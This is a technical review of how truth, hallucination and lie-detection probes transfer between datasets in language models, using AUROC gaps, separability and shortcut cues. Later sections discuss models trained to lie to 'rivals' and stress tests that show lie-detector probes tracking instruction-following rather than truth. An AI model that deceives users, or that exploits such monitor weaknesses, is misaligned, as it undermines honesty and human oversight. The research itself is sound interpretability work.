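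The 95% interval for the difference between the two directions excluded zero in 14 of 28 pairs for Qwen3-32B, in 13 for Mistral-24B and in 9 for Qwen3-32B on a second collection of texts. If transfer were perfectly symmetric, about 1.4 of 28 intervals would exclude zero by chance. By the same calculation for probes, about two of the 45 pairs that Orgad and colleagues tested on each model would look asymmetric by chance, so the interval for a single striking pair is not enough to show that its transfer is asymmetric.

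The study also summarizes the whole matrix by correlating each effect with the effect in the opposite direction. A perfectly symmetric matrix would have a correlation of 1, and the three measured values are 0.304, 0.290 and 0.262. Noise alone can pull this correlation below 1, so the study bases its claim on the intervals for individual pairs.

Comparing this correlation with that of a shuffled matrix would test only whether transfer is more symmetric than chance. Shuffling breaks the link between transfer from A to B and transfer from B to A, so shuffled matrices have a correlation near 0. The correlation here is 0.304, with an interval from 0.177 to 0.409, which is evidence of some symmetry.

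For the six transfer scores of Cavus and colleagues, the same correlation is −0.91, so good transfer in one direction tends to go with poor transfer in the other. Three pairs are too few for a statistical test, but the value reflects how consistently probes transfer well to BioASQ and poorly from it.

For probes, the bootstrap has to resample the training questions as well as the test questions, and refit both probes each time. An interval based only on resampled test questions would leave out the variation that Cavus and colleagues saw between runs.

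### A fair comparison, and the gaps that remain

A two-way comparison that avoids these problems would work as follows:

1. Use the same model, prompt style, marking rule and treatment of refusals for both datasets.
2. Train both probes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and make the test sets equal too. *How well do truth probes generalise?* goes part of the way, with 400 training questions for every probe and up to 2,000 different questions for testing.
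3. Read both probes at the same layer and token, chosen before looking at any transfer score. Better still, report both directions at every layer.
4. Use the same kind of probe and the same penalty on large weights.
5. Report AUROC without folding. Add balanced accuracy, with and without recentring, if the probe is meant to give verdicts.
6. Refit both probes on resampled data and give an interval for the difference between the two scores.
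7. Publish the whole matrix, including the pairs without a gap.

No experiment on record meets all of these conditions, but some come close enough to judge. The gap of 0.347 between MNLI and TriviaQA, reported by Kumaran and colleagues, is the least likely to come from how transfer was measured. Both probes use the same layer and token, and the scores are unfolded AUROCs. The gap is also hard to explain by sample size, since MNLI is the better source despite being the smaller dataset. However, the probes predict self-judgement, so the gap is only indirect evidence about correctness.

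The 0.242 gap between the two transfer directions for TriviaQA and BioASQ is the best supported of the gaps in correctness probes. Cavus and colleagues let every probe choose from the same neurons across all layers, so neither direction has the advantage of a better layer. Both scores are above 0.5, so folding would not change them, and in-domain scores for these datasets differed by less than 0.01 between runs. Unequal training sets and the sparse probes themselves may still contribute, but they would have to account for a very large difference.

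The gap of 0.163 between NQ-Open and BioASQ is probably too large to be noise, but it depends on the least stable of the three probes.

The evidence from the trivia and mathematics case is much weaker than its prominence suggests. The two directions may use different layers, folding may have changed the sign of the gap, and the Math probe had a fifth of the training data. Researchers should repeat the experiment with the same layer, unfolded scores and equal sample sizes before trying to explain why trivia transfers to mathematics.

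## The explanation from the test dataset: some datasets are easier to be tested on

All three probes that Cavus and colleagues trained score highest on BioASQ, including the two trained on other datasets. If this is because correct and wrong answers lie further apart on BioASQ, the gap between transfer directions reflects how easy each dataset is as a test, and is little evidence of what the probes learned. The in-domain scores are consistent with this, with BioASQ highest, TriviaQA second and NQ-Open third. The order is the same in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, where the AUROCs are 0.955, 0.735 and 0.612.

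Marking errors can make a dataset harder to be tested on. Suppose a fraction ε of the target's marks are wrong, equally often for right and wrong answers, and the two classes are the same size. A probe that would have an AUROC of a with perfect marks then gets 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(a − 0.5). Kumaran and colleagues marked first answers on TriviaQA by exact text matching and by GPT-4o grading, and the two methods agreed on 93.2% of answers. If 7% of marks were wrong, a score of 0.95 would drop to 0.89. Such errors lower every probe's score on that dataset. Marking errors in the source matter less, because in a large training set they mostly average out and leave the probe direction about the same.

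### The AUROC of a transferred probe

We can make the argument exact if activations follow normal distributions. Let μ_B⁺ and μ_B⁻ be the mean activations for dataset B's correct and wrong answers, and let δ_B = μ_B⁺ − μ_B⁻. Both classes have the same covariance Σ_B, a table of how much each number in the activation varies within a class and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together.

Now take a probe with direction w_A, trained on dataset A, and apply it to one random correct answer and one random wrong answer from B. Each score is a weighted sum of normally distributed numbers, so it is normally distributed too. The difference between the two scores has mean w_A·δ_B. Its variance is 2 w_A·Σ_B w_A, because each of the two answers contributes w_A·Σ_B w_A. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

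AUROC(A→B) = Φ( w_A·δ_B / √(2 w_A·Σ_B w_A) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probe's constant b cancels out.

The best linear probe for B is the direction that makes the fraction as large as possible, which is w_B = Σ_B⁻¹δ_B. This probe gives little weight to directions in which answers of the same class already vary a lot. Its fraction equals D_B/√2, where

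D_B = √(δ_B·Σ_B⁻¹δ_B)

D_B is the target separability, the distance between B's correct and wrong answers along the best direction, in standard deviations. For any other probe, replacing δ_B with Σ_B w_B splits the fraction into two factors:

AUROC(A→B) = Φ( c·D_B / √2 )

c = w_A·Σ_B w_B / ( √(w_A·Σ_B w_A) · √(w_B·Σ_B w_B) )

The factor c is the covariance-weighted cosine of the two probe directions. It lies between −1 and 1, and it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores among B's answers of the same class. It reduces to the ordinary cosine when all activation numbers vary equally and independently.

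The weighting can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose two probes use only two numbers, with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first number has a variance of 100 in the target data and the second a variance of 1, the first number accounts for most of the variation in both scores, and c is 0.83.

### A gap from separability alone

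Suppose A and B share the same covariance Σ and each probe is the best one for its own dataset. Swapping w_A and w_B then leaves the formula for c unchanged, so c is the same in both directions. The two transfer scores are Φ(c·D_B/√2) and Φ(c·D_A/√2), which can differ only if D_A and D_B do, so this is the strongest case for the explanation from the test dataset.

The gap can be large. With c = 0.6, D_A = 1 and D_B = 3, the in-domain scores are 0.76 on A and 0.98 on B, while the transfer scores are 0.90 from A to B and 0.66 from B to A. These numbers resemble those for TriviaQA and BioASQ, even though the two probes are equally good at finding what the datasets share.

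The same assumptions rule out some results. If c is positive, the transfer score must be higher when testing on the more separable dataset. Both transfer scores must fall on the same side of 0.5, because c has the same sign in both directions. The in-domain scores also limit how large the gap can be, so a measured gap above that limit must have another cause. The gap is zero at c = 0, where both probes score at chance, peaks somewhere between c = 0 and c = 1, and equals the difference between the in-domain scores at c = 1. In the example, the peak is 0.24, at c = 0.74.

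### How well real activations fit the model

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) studied the shape of the signal directly, using three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, while HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial contain conversations. The texts come in pairs, one factual and one hallucinated, so the labels apply to supplied text and not to the model's own answers.

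A difference in means accounts for nearly all of the linear signal in this setting. When Lee and colleagues removed the direction δ from the activations, the average AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.499. On TruthfulQA, the 20 largest variances in the factual class closely matched those in the hallucinated class, with correlations above 0.96. This makes it plausible that the two classes have the same covariance, although the comparison covers only the sizes of the variances, not their directions.

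The assumption of normal distributions failed a statistical test in all nine combinations of model and dataset. With thousands of examples, such a test detects even harmless departures, so checking the formula itself is more useful. Lee and colleagues report the distance between the two means along δ, in standard deviations, and the AUROC of a probe that uses only δ. Dividing the distance by √2 and applying Φ should reproduce the AUROC. The result is within 0.005 of the reported AUROC for every model on HaluEval-Dialogue and within 0.02 on FaithDial, but it is 0.05 to 0.07 too high on TruthfulQA. The normal model is therefore accurate enough to analyse a gap of 0.24, but its errors on TruthfulQA are larger than a gap of 0.04.

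The assumption that both datasets share a covariance is harder to defend. Trivia questions and biomedical questions differ in topic and wording, so their activations probably vary along different directions, and shortcut cues could add to the difference. The two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) show how much a difference in covariance can matter. Their c is 0.83 on the target where the first number varies far more than the second, but −0.8 on a target where both vary equally. Transfer would then score 0.88 in one direction and 0.13 in the other, even if both datasets had a separability of 2.

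### The covariance-weighted cosine in a large model

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) measures the covariance-weighted cosine, which it calls Mahalanobis cosine similarity, in Llama 3.3 70B. Its probes separate true from false statements, or honest from deceptive responses. The datasets cover five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), several published tests of deception, and two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

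Across ordered pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicts the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98 (the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine is close to zero for most pairs, whether transfer works or not. A probe trained on definitional truths scores 0.99 on empirical ones, and a probe trained on sycophantic lying scores 0.60 on definitional truths, but the ordinary cosines for these two pairs differ little. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, yet nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 200 directions. The remaining directions add noise to the ordinary cosine and have almost no effect on the scores.

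Ying and colleagues use the covariance of all the target's activations, including the difference between the classes, so their measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores over the whole target dataset. It is somewhat higher than the within-class c. For example, if the target's best probe scores 0.95 and the classes are the same size, a c of 0.50 becomes 0.66. The measure requires a probe trained on the target's labels, so it describes a transfer result more than it predicts one. If the target's own probe is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores correlate closely with it must also do well on the target.

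Ying and colleagues give no theoretical explanation for the straight-line relation, but the normal model provides one. For a target whose best probe has an AUROC of 0.99, full-covariance cosines of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 give AUROCs of 0.62, 0.75 and 0.88. These are within 0.015 of a straight line from 0.50 to 0.99.

But the slope of the line depends on separability. At a cosine of 0.60, the model gives an AUROC of 0.62 if the target's in-domain score is 0.70, 0.77 if it is 0.95, and 0.82 if it is 0.999. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, every in-domain score exceeds 0.95, so the slope hardly varies and one line fits all pairs. They also ran simulations with five artificial distributions, some far from normal. Each simulation scored all its probes on a single test set, which held separability fixed, and the weighted cosine reached an R² of at least 0.957, compared with at most 0.553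 for the ordinary cosine. These results are strong evidence that c determines transfer when targets are equally separable, but they don't show how much of the gap separability explains in datasets like those of Cavus and colleagues, where in-domain scores range from 0.70 to 0.97.

The high in-domain scores also mean that any large direction gap in this model must come mostly from c. Ordinary truth probes score about 0.55 on the two special kinds of lying. In the other direction, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scores about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. With a shared covariance and optimal probes, both scores would be on the same side of 0.5.

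### Removing separability from the measured gaps

If D_B affects every score on dataset B in the same way, dividing by the in-domain score should remove it. The division has to take place inside Φ, so both scores must first become normal quantiles:

transfer ratio(A→B) = Φ⁻¹(AUROC(A→B)) / Φ⁻¹(AUROC(B→B))

The numerator is c·D_B/√2. If B's own probe is the best one for B, the denominator is D_B/√2 and the ratio estimates c. For TriviaQA to BioASQ, the transfer score of 0.868 corresponds to a quantile of 1.117 and the in-domain score of 0.969 to a quantile of 1.866, so the ratio is 0.60.

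The first six rows below use scores from Cavus and colleagues. The last two use scores from Kumaran and colleagues, whose probes predict the model's self-judgement.

| Transfer | AUROC | Target's in-domain AUROC | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA to BioASQ | 0.868 | 0.969 | 0.60 |
| BioASQ to TriviaQA | 0.626 | 0.811 | 0.36 |
| NQ-Open to BioASQ | 0.809 | 0.969 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ to NQ-Open | 0.646 | 0.702 | 0.71 |
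| TriviaQA to NQ-Open | 0.721 | 0.702 | 1.10 |
| NQ-Open to TriviaQA | 0.684 | 0.811 | 0.54 |
| MNLI to TriviaQA | 0.934 | 0.986 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA to MNLI | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.20 |

Separability could account for roughly half to two-thirds of the measured gap of 0.242 between TriviaQA and BioASQ. Separability alone would produce a gap of 0.17 if c were 0.60 in both directions, and 0.13 if c were 0.36. No value of c would produce a gap above 0.17 with these in-domain scores. Separability could explain the whole gap if BioASQ were much more separable than its own probe suggests, but the best possible AUROC there would have to be about 0.999, and Cavus and colleagues measured 0.969. Using the in-domain scores from their other runs changes c only slightly, from 0.60 and 0.36 to 0.57 and 0.35.

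NQ-Open and BioASQ give the opposite result. The raw gap of 0.163 favours transfer to BioASQ, but the ratio is higher in the other direction. Separability more than explains the gap, since a common c of 0.47 would have produced a gap of 0.21. The reversal is uncertain, though, because the ratio for BioASQ to NQ-Open depends on NQ-Open's unstable in-domain score. With the 0.628 from the other run, the ratio would be 1.15 instead of 0.71. If the best possible probe for NQ-Open scored 0.79, the ratio would be 0.47, the same as in the other direction.

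The true c cannot exceed 1, but the measured ratio for TriviaQA to NQ-Open is 1.10 because the TriviaQA probe scores higher on NQ-Open than NQ-Open's own probe, which therefore cannot be the best one available. The difference is only 0.019 and could be noise, but the lower score in the other run also indicates that such a sparse fit can miss much of the signal. Whenever a target's own probe is poor, the measured in-domain score understates separability and the ratio is too high.

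Separability explains the asymmetry between MNLI and TriviaQA least well. TriviaQA is more separable and gets the better transfer score, as the explanation requires, but the ratios are 0.69 and 0.20. The largest gap that separability could produce is 0.16, less than half of the measured 0.347. Even if the best probe on TriviaQA scored 0.999, the largest possible gap would be 0.23.

For the probes that predict whether the model's second answer will be correct, transfer is sometimes worse to the dataset with higher separability. Among questions the model first got wrong, these probes score 0.811 in-domain on MNLI and 0.752 on TriviaQA. MNLI should therefore be the easier target, but transfer to TriviaQA scores 0.092 higher than transfer to MNLI. Over all answers, the in-domain scores are far apart, at 0.891 for TriviaQA and 0.697 for MNLI, but transfer is almost equally bad in both directions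 (0.549 and 0.560).

One result that does fit this explanation comes from answers that the model changed, where the gap reverses and MNLI is also the more separable dataset (0.857 against 0.617). But transfer to TriviaQA is slightly below chance on these answers, so the datasets share little signal that separability could magnify.

### Adding up the gaps around a cycle

The transfer ratio is only as reliable as the in-domain scores. With three datasets, another test can do without them. Suppose each transfer score is the sum of a source effect s, for how good the training dataset is, and a target effect t, for how easy the test dataset is:

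score(A→B) = s_A + t_B

The direction gap from A to B is then

(s_A + t_B) − (s_B + t_A) = (t_B − s_B) − (t_A − s_A)

So every gap is the difference between two numbers, one for each dataset. If we add the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, each number is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. A large sum would mean that at least some gaps depend on the particular pair, for example if A transfers well to B, B to C and C to A, but none of them transfer well in reverse.

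For Cavus and colleagues, the gaps are 0.242 from TriviaQA to BioASQ, −0.163 from BioASQ to NQ-Open and −0.037 from NQ-Open to TriviaQA. They add up to 0.042. A second test is possible with scores that Lee and colleagues report for Mistral 7B, after they adapted each probe with 500 examples from the target:

| | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on HaluEval | Tested on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on TruthfulQA** | 0.926 | 0.746 | 0.679 |
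| **Trained on HaluEval** | 0.694 | 0.936 | 0.641 |
| **Trained on FaithDial** | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.931 |

The gaps are 0.052 from TruthfulQA to HaluEval, −0.101 from HaluEval to FaithDial and 0.037 from FaithDial to TruthfulQA, and they sum to −0.012. Both sums are small compared with the largest gap in their cycle.

A sum of 0.042 wouldn't be evidence against separability in any case, because target effects are not exactly additive in AUROC when some pairs of datasets are more alike than others. For example, if separability were the only cause of the gaps, the in-domain scores of Cavus and colleagues would still give a sum of about 0.04 with a c of 0.8 for TriviaQA and BioASQ and 0.4 for the other two pairs.

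This is only weak support. If the three gaps in a cycle kept their sizes but had random signs, their sum could take four values, ignoring the overall sign. The measured sum is the smallest of the four in both studies, which would happen by chance one time in four for each study and one time in sixteen for both. A large transfer matrix would allow a much better test. Orgad and colleagues used ten datasets, which give 36 independent cycles.

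A zero sum also isn't evidence that the gaps come from the test dataset rather than the training dataset, because they would still cancel if all targets were equally easy and only the sources differed. Separating the two effects requires comparing both datasets against a common third one. The probe trained on NQ-Open scores 0.125 higher on BioASQ than on TriviaQA, which is a difference between targets. On NQ-Open, the TriviaQA probe scores 0.075 higher than the BioASQ probe, which is a difference between sources. Together these differences make up 0.200 of the 0.242 gap between TriviaQA and BioASQ, and the remaining 0.042 is the cycle sum. BioASQ appears to be both an easier target than TriviaQA and a worse source. Every figure in this split involves NQ-Open, so run-to-run variation could change the proportions considerably.

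The same split for HaluEval and FaithDial, with TruthfulQA as the third dataset, attributes 0.067 of the 0.101 gap to the targets and 0.022 to the sources. But in-domain scores across the three datasets range only from 0.926 to 0.936, so differences in separability could explain at most about 0.01 of the gap. A dataset can therefore be hard for probes trained elsewhere even when a probe trained on it scores well. FaithDial is the hardest of the three targets for transferred probes, though its in-domain score is in the middle. The adaptation step complicates the comparison because every probe had already learned something from its target, which may have helped more on some targets than on others.

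### Similarities with one value and with two

Lee and colleagues also measured the ordinary cosine between the mean differences δ of each pair of datasets. For Mistral, it is 0.126 for TruthfulQA and HaluEval, 0.139 for TruthfulQA and FaithDial, and 0.087 for HaluEval and FaithDial. Two random directions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013, so the datasets have a little in common. Two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories have an average cosine of 0.849 across the three models.

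Before adaptation, this cosine has a correlation of 0.86 with the transfer AUROC over six transfers. But both directions of a pair share the same cosine, so the six transfers have only three different values. HaluEval and FaithDial have a cosine of 0.087, while their scores after adaptation are 0.641 in one direction and 0.742 in the other. The covariance-weighted cosine can do better because it uses the target's covariance, which changes when source and target are swapped.

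Learning theory offers another measure with a separate value for each direction, the transfer exponent, which Hanneke and Kpotufe introduced in 2019. Excess error is how much worse a classifier does than the best one available for the same dataset. An exponent ρ from A to B means that, for every classifier under consideration, the excess error on B raised to the power ρ is at most a constant times the excess error on A. Cutting the excess error on A to a hundredth of its value therefore cuts the upper bound on B's excess error to a hundredth if ρ is 1, but only to a tenth if ρ is 2.

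The exponent from B to A can be quite different. Suppose two features both predict correctness perfectly in A, but only one of them predicts it in B. A classifier can be perfect on A using either feature, so doing well on A does not guarantee doing well on B. A classifier that does well on B must use the feature that predicts correctness there, and that feature also works on A. Because the exponent compares each classifier with the best one for the same dataset, this asymmetry would remain even if A and B were equally easy to be tested on.

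## The explanation from the training dataset: some datasets teach cues that fail elsewhere

In Cavus and colleagues' experiments, the probe trained on BioASQ had the highest in-domain score but transferred worst. This can happen when a probe learns a shortcut cue. Suppose a model gets most questions about common diseases right and most about obscure genes wrong. A probe trained on these questions can score well by detecting gene names. Gene names are rare in trivia about sport or geography, so the part of the probe that detects them would add only noise there.

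A varied dataset makes such cues less useful. TriviaQA covers so many subjects that no single one separates right answers from wrong ones, so the best probe relies more on signals that correlate with correctness across subjects. If those signals also correlate with correctness on biomedical questions, the trivia probe transfers to them. Transfer should therefore work better from varied datasets to narrow ones than in reverse.

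### A two-feature example

Suppose each activation contains only two numbers, a general correctness signal and a shortcut cue. In the varied dataset A, correct answers average 2 points higher than wrong ones on the general signal and the same on the cue, so δ_A = (2, 0). In the narrow dataset B, they average 1.5 points higher on the general signal and 3 points higher on the cue, so δ_B = (1.5, 3). Within each class, the two numbers are independent and each has a variance of 1.

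The best probe for each dataset then uses δ as its weights, so w_A = (2, 0) and w_B = (1.5, 3). The formula for normally distributed activations gives

AUROC(A→B) = Φ( 3 / √(2 × 4) ) = 0.856

AUROC(B→A) = Φ( 3 / √(2 × 11.25) ) = 0.736

The numerator w·δ is 3 in both directions. The B probe does worse because its large weight on the cue adds noise on A, where the cue carries no information.

The covariance-weighted cosine is 0.45 in both directions, so the formula attributes the whole gap of 0.12 to B's higher separability. But B is more separable only because its correct and wrong answers differ on the cue. Without that difference, B would be less separable than A, and the B probe would score 0.921 on A. The A probe doesn't use the cue, so it scores 0.856 on B either way. The cue therefore affects the gap only by making B a worse dataset to train on.

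The cue can also vary more in A than in B, because A covers more topics. If its variance in A is 9 instead of 1, the score for training on B and testing on A falls to 0.592. The score for training on A and testing on B does not change, because the best probe for A still gives the cue no weight.

| | A in-domain | B in-domain | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No cue in B** | 0.921 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.921 |
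| **Cue in B, variance 1 in A** | 0.921 | 0.991 | 0.856 | 0.736 |
| **Cue in B, variance 9 in A** | 0.921 | 0.991 | 0.856 | 0.592 |

The gap is now 0.26. Neither dataset's separability has changed, so separability still accounts for only 0.12 of it. The other 0.14 comes from the covariance-weighted cosine, which is still 0.45 on B but is now only 0.16 on A. B still has the higher in-domain score, so a researcher who chose the training dataset by that score would pick the one that transfers worse.

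### How large a cue BioASQ would need

The same model can reproduce the scores for TriviaQA and BioASQ, with TriviaQA as the varied dataset. If the TriviaQA probe uses only the general signal, its in-domain score of 0.811 means that right and wrong TriviaQA answers differ by 1.25 standard deviations on that signal. Its score of 0.868 on BioASQ implies a difference of 1.58 there. To reach 0.969 in-domain, the BioASQ probe would also need a cue on which right and wrong BioASQ answers differ by 2.11 standard deviations. For the BioASQ probe to score only 0.626 on TriviaQA, the cue's variance would have to be about 3.6 there, compared with 1 in BioASQ.

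With these numbers, the gap of 0.242 has three parts. Without the cue, the BioASQ probe would score 0.811 on TriviaQA, which leaves a gap of 0.057 because the general signal is stronger in BioASQ. The cue's weight lowers the score to 0.70, and the cue's extra variance in TriviaQA lowers it further to 0.626.

This calculation shows that such a cue could be of moderate size, but it isn't evidence that BioASQ contains one, because a model with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any four scores. The earlier estimate was that separability could explain half to two-thirds of the gap. If a cue produced much of BioASQ's separability, most of that share would really come from the training dataset.

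ConfabQA may teach a more specific cue, since a probe can do well there by detecting whether a question is about something recent. On Llama, the ConfabQA probe transfers badly to PopQA, while the PopQA probe transfers well to ConfabQA. A shortcut cue would produce this pattern, although thresholds and refusals also affect those results.

### Varied and narrow sources

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) compares a varied training dataset with narrower ones in 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The datasets contain statements about where cities are, which conditions medicines treat, or what words mean. The probes classify each statement as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements mention invented cities, medicines or words that the models cannot know about.

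The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which measure how well the predicted classes match the actual ones. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0. These are the averages over the 16 models:

| | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on cities** | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| **Trained on medicines** | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| **Trained on words** | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

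Probes trained on words score 0.896 on cities, while probes trained on cities score 0.633 on words, a gap of 0.263. Probes trained on cities have the best in-domain score and the two worst transfer scores, as do probes trained on BioASQ.

Part of the gap arises because cities are an easier target than words. Probes trained on medicines score 0.120 higher on cities than on words. Cities are also a worse training source, since word probes beat city probes by 0.099 when both are tested on medicines. Those last two scores have standard errors of 0.016 and 0.030, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The remaining 0.044 of the gap is specific to the pair.

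Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute the better transfer of word probes to the wide range of topics that word definitions cover. This is plausible, but they did not vary the range of topics on its own, and the datasets also differ in wording and probably in how well the models know the facts. The correlation coefficient also depends on thresholds, so a shift in the activations could explain some of the city probes' drop in performance. The probes classify statements that the experimenters supplied, so the result may not hold for a model's own answers.

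Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested the effect of more varied training data by adding datasets, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a probe on Llama 2 7B using only TruthfulQA. The probe was 82.28% accurate on unseen TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54.44% on other datasets, barely above guessing. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63.31% accuracy on other datasets, so the model had useful information that the probe missed.

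Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on eight others from three held-out task types (sentence completion, short factual answers and summarisation). Accuracy rose to about 70%, 14 points higher than with a probe trained on a single dataset. An average of ten examples per dataset, or about 410 in total, was enough for high performance.

Variety could explain the improvement, but so could similarity, because adding datasets makes it more likely that one of them resembles the target. The training data included long-answer versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the test data included short-answer versions of both. The probes also have no constant b and classify every answer by whether its score is above zero, so a shift in the activations could explain some of the poor transfer from TruthfulQA. The experiment supports the claim that varied data make a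 better source, but it doesn't measure a direction gap because it didn't test the reverse transfer.

### When a cue matches the label exactly

In the two-feature example, the general signal and the cue are separate numbers with different amounts of noise, so the best probe for B uses both. A harder problem arises when two different prediction targets both match the training labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a simple game.

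The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model earns rewards for telling allies the true bit and telling rivals the opposite. After training, a Gemma 2 9B model lied in every rival trial that Jayabahu evaluated. The probes predict the true bit from the model's activations just before it answers.

In ally trials, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer, which is the answer the model is supposed to give. The labels for a probe trained only on these trials are therefore the same whether it is meant to predict the truth or the prescribed answer. In rival trials, the two are opposites. The ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly by the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival trials together, they scored 1.000 on the same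 rival trials.

The labels do not determine which of the two a probe will follow. On a Llama 3.1 8B model that learned to give every rival the same answer, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.815 for the true bit in rival trials. In another experiment, two probes on the same model classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A perfect in-domain score therefore does not guarantee that a probe predicts the intended property.

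The mixed training set was about twice as large as the ally set and included labelled rival trials, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The probes could also be detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a variant where Qwen2.5-14B had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, mixed training still gave 1.000 in the later layers, while training on ally trials gave 0.285 at layer 40. However, that model lied in only about 64% of rival trials.

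Perfect aliasing can also make transfer fail in both directions, because a probe trained only on rival trials would face the same ambiguity as one trained only on ally trials. One-way transfer requires a dataset that separates the two labels. Suppose one dataset contains only ally trials, and another contains equal numbers of ally and rival trials. A probe that learned the prescribed answer from the ally dataset would score about 0.5 for the truth on the mixed dataset, because it would be right on ally trials and wrong on rival trials. A probe trained on the mixed dataset should still work on ally trials, but this prediction is unchecked because Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' scores on those trials.

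### Cues in existing lie detectors

A similar ambiguity affects probes proposed as lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Developers train language models to be honest, so a false answer usually also breaks a rule the model has learned to follow. A probe trained on ordinary true and false answers might therefore detect rule-breaking instead of falsehood.

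To separate correctness from instruction-following, von Klinski and colleagues used prompts where the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", uses parentheses, while the incorrect answer, "[11]", follows the instruction. All but one of the existing probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393, so they tended to rank the incorrect answers as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked incorrect answers above correct ones in other tests.

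One of the failing probes, trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, scored 0.105. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" to its training data, along with an instruction to always answer "No". The correct answer, "Yes", breaks the instruction, so a probe can no longer use obedience as a cue for truth. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test. The researchers did not find this surprising, because they had designed the training data to remove this cue.

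Its results are more informative on another test, in which the model plays a character such as a flat-earther and the probe compares true and false answers that follow the same role-play prompt. The probe trained on cities and Spanish words scores 0.885, and the new probe scores 0.976. The added questions also introduced a new topic, chemical symbols, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from removing the cue.

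The role-play data also show that a high transfer score can come from a cue shared by the source and target. In the original data, all the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and all the false ones followed a role-play prompt. One existing probe uses the model's activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". It scored 0.901 on the original data but 0.328 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

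More data alone does not solve this problem. The probe with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, had the lowest score on the bracket test, 0.032. Variety helps when it includes examples in which the cue and the truth disagree, but a dataset could cover thousands of topics without containing any. It is also hard to know when every cue is gone. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the bracket test and on two tests for other cues, but it scored only 0.171 on role-play answers under a shared prompt.

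### A parallel in predicting output length

The output-length probes in *How Much is Left?* are a cleaner example of a shortcut. The study's synthetic tasks are counting up from 0 to a given number and counting down from it. The baseline is the error from always guessing the target's median. Probes trained on ordinary answers beat this baseline on counting tasks in 10 of 18 transfers, while probes trained on counting tasks beat it on ordinary answers in none of 22.

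The paper suggests that in counting tasks, a single feature of the prompt determines output length, so a probe can use anything that correlates with that feature. Ordinary answers vary in more ways, so a probe trained on them needs a signal that works across many kinds of prompt.

Part of the difference could come from sample size, since each counting task has only 301 training examples and the ordinary datasets have between about 500 and 10,000. But the two counting tasks are equally large and cover the same range of numbers, and transfer between them is also asymmetric. These are the average errors on Llama 3.1 8B, in tokens:

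| | Tested on counting up | Tested on counting down |
|---|---|---|
| **Always guessing the median** | 118 | 118 |
| **Trained on counting up** | 35 | 99 |
| **Trained on counting down** | 184 | 4 |

The probe trained on counting down is the more accurate one in-domain, but it does far worse than the baseline on counting up. A simple shortcut could explain this. When a model counts down to zero, the probe can use the last number written to determine how many are left, but this doesn't work when the model counts up.

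If each number takes two tokens, a probe that used this shortcut, relying only on the latest number, would have an average error of about 200 tokens on counting up. The measured error is 184. The same assumption predicts a baseline error of 117, almost exactly the measured value. The probe's errors are close to what the shortcut would produce, but it could still have learned something else.

In the other two models, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B, training on counting up and testing on counting down also gave smaller errors than the reverse. Sample size and range of topics can't explain this difference, because both are the same for the two counting tasks.

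### Variety compared with size, difficulty and topic

Comparisons between natural datasets rarely isolate the effect of variety. Datasets that cover more topics are often larger, and they also differ in difficulty, which affects how many wrong answers the probe can learn from. They can also provide different numbers of labels per answer. The length probes, for instance, learn from every token in an answer, so a long answer counts for more than a short one.

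In the length probes, no single one of these properties predicts transfer well. On Llama, a probe trained on about 500 long reasoning answers beats the baseline on three of four other datasets, while one trained on about 7,450 answers to grade-school maths problems does so on only one, which suggests that dataset size is not decisive. On Olmo, the probe trained on grade-school maths succeeds on all six other datasets, while one trained on multiple-choice questions from many subjects succeeds on only three, so a wide range of topics did not make that dataset a better source. The same dataset can be a good source for one model and a poor one for another, possibly because the models write different answers to the same questions.

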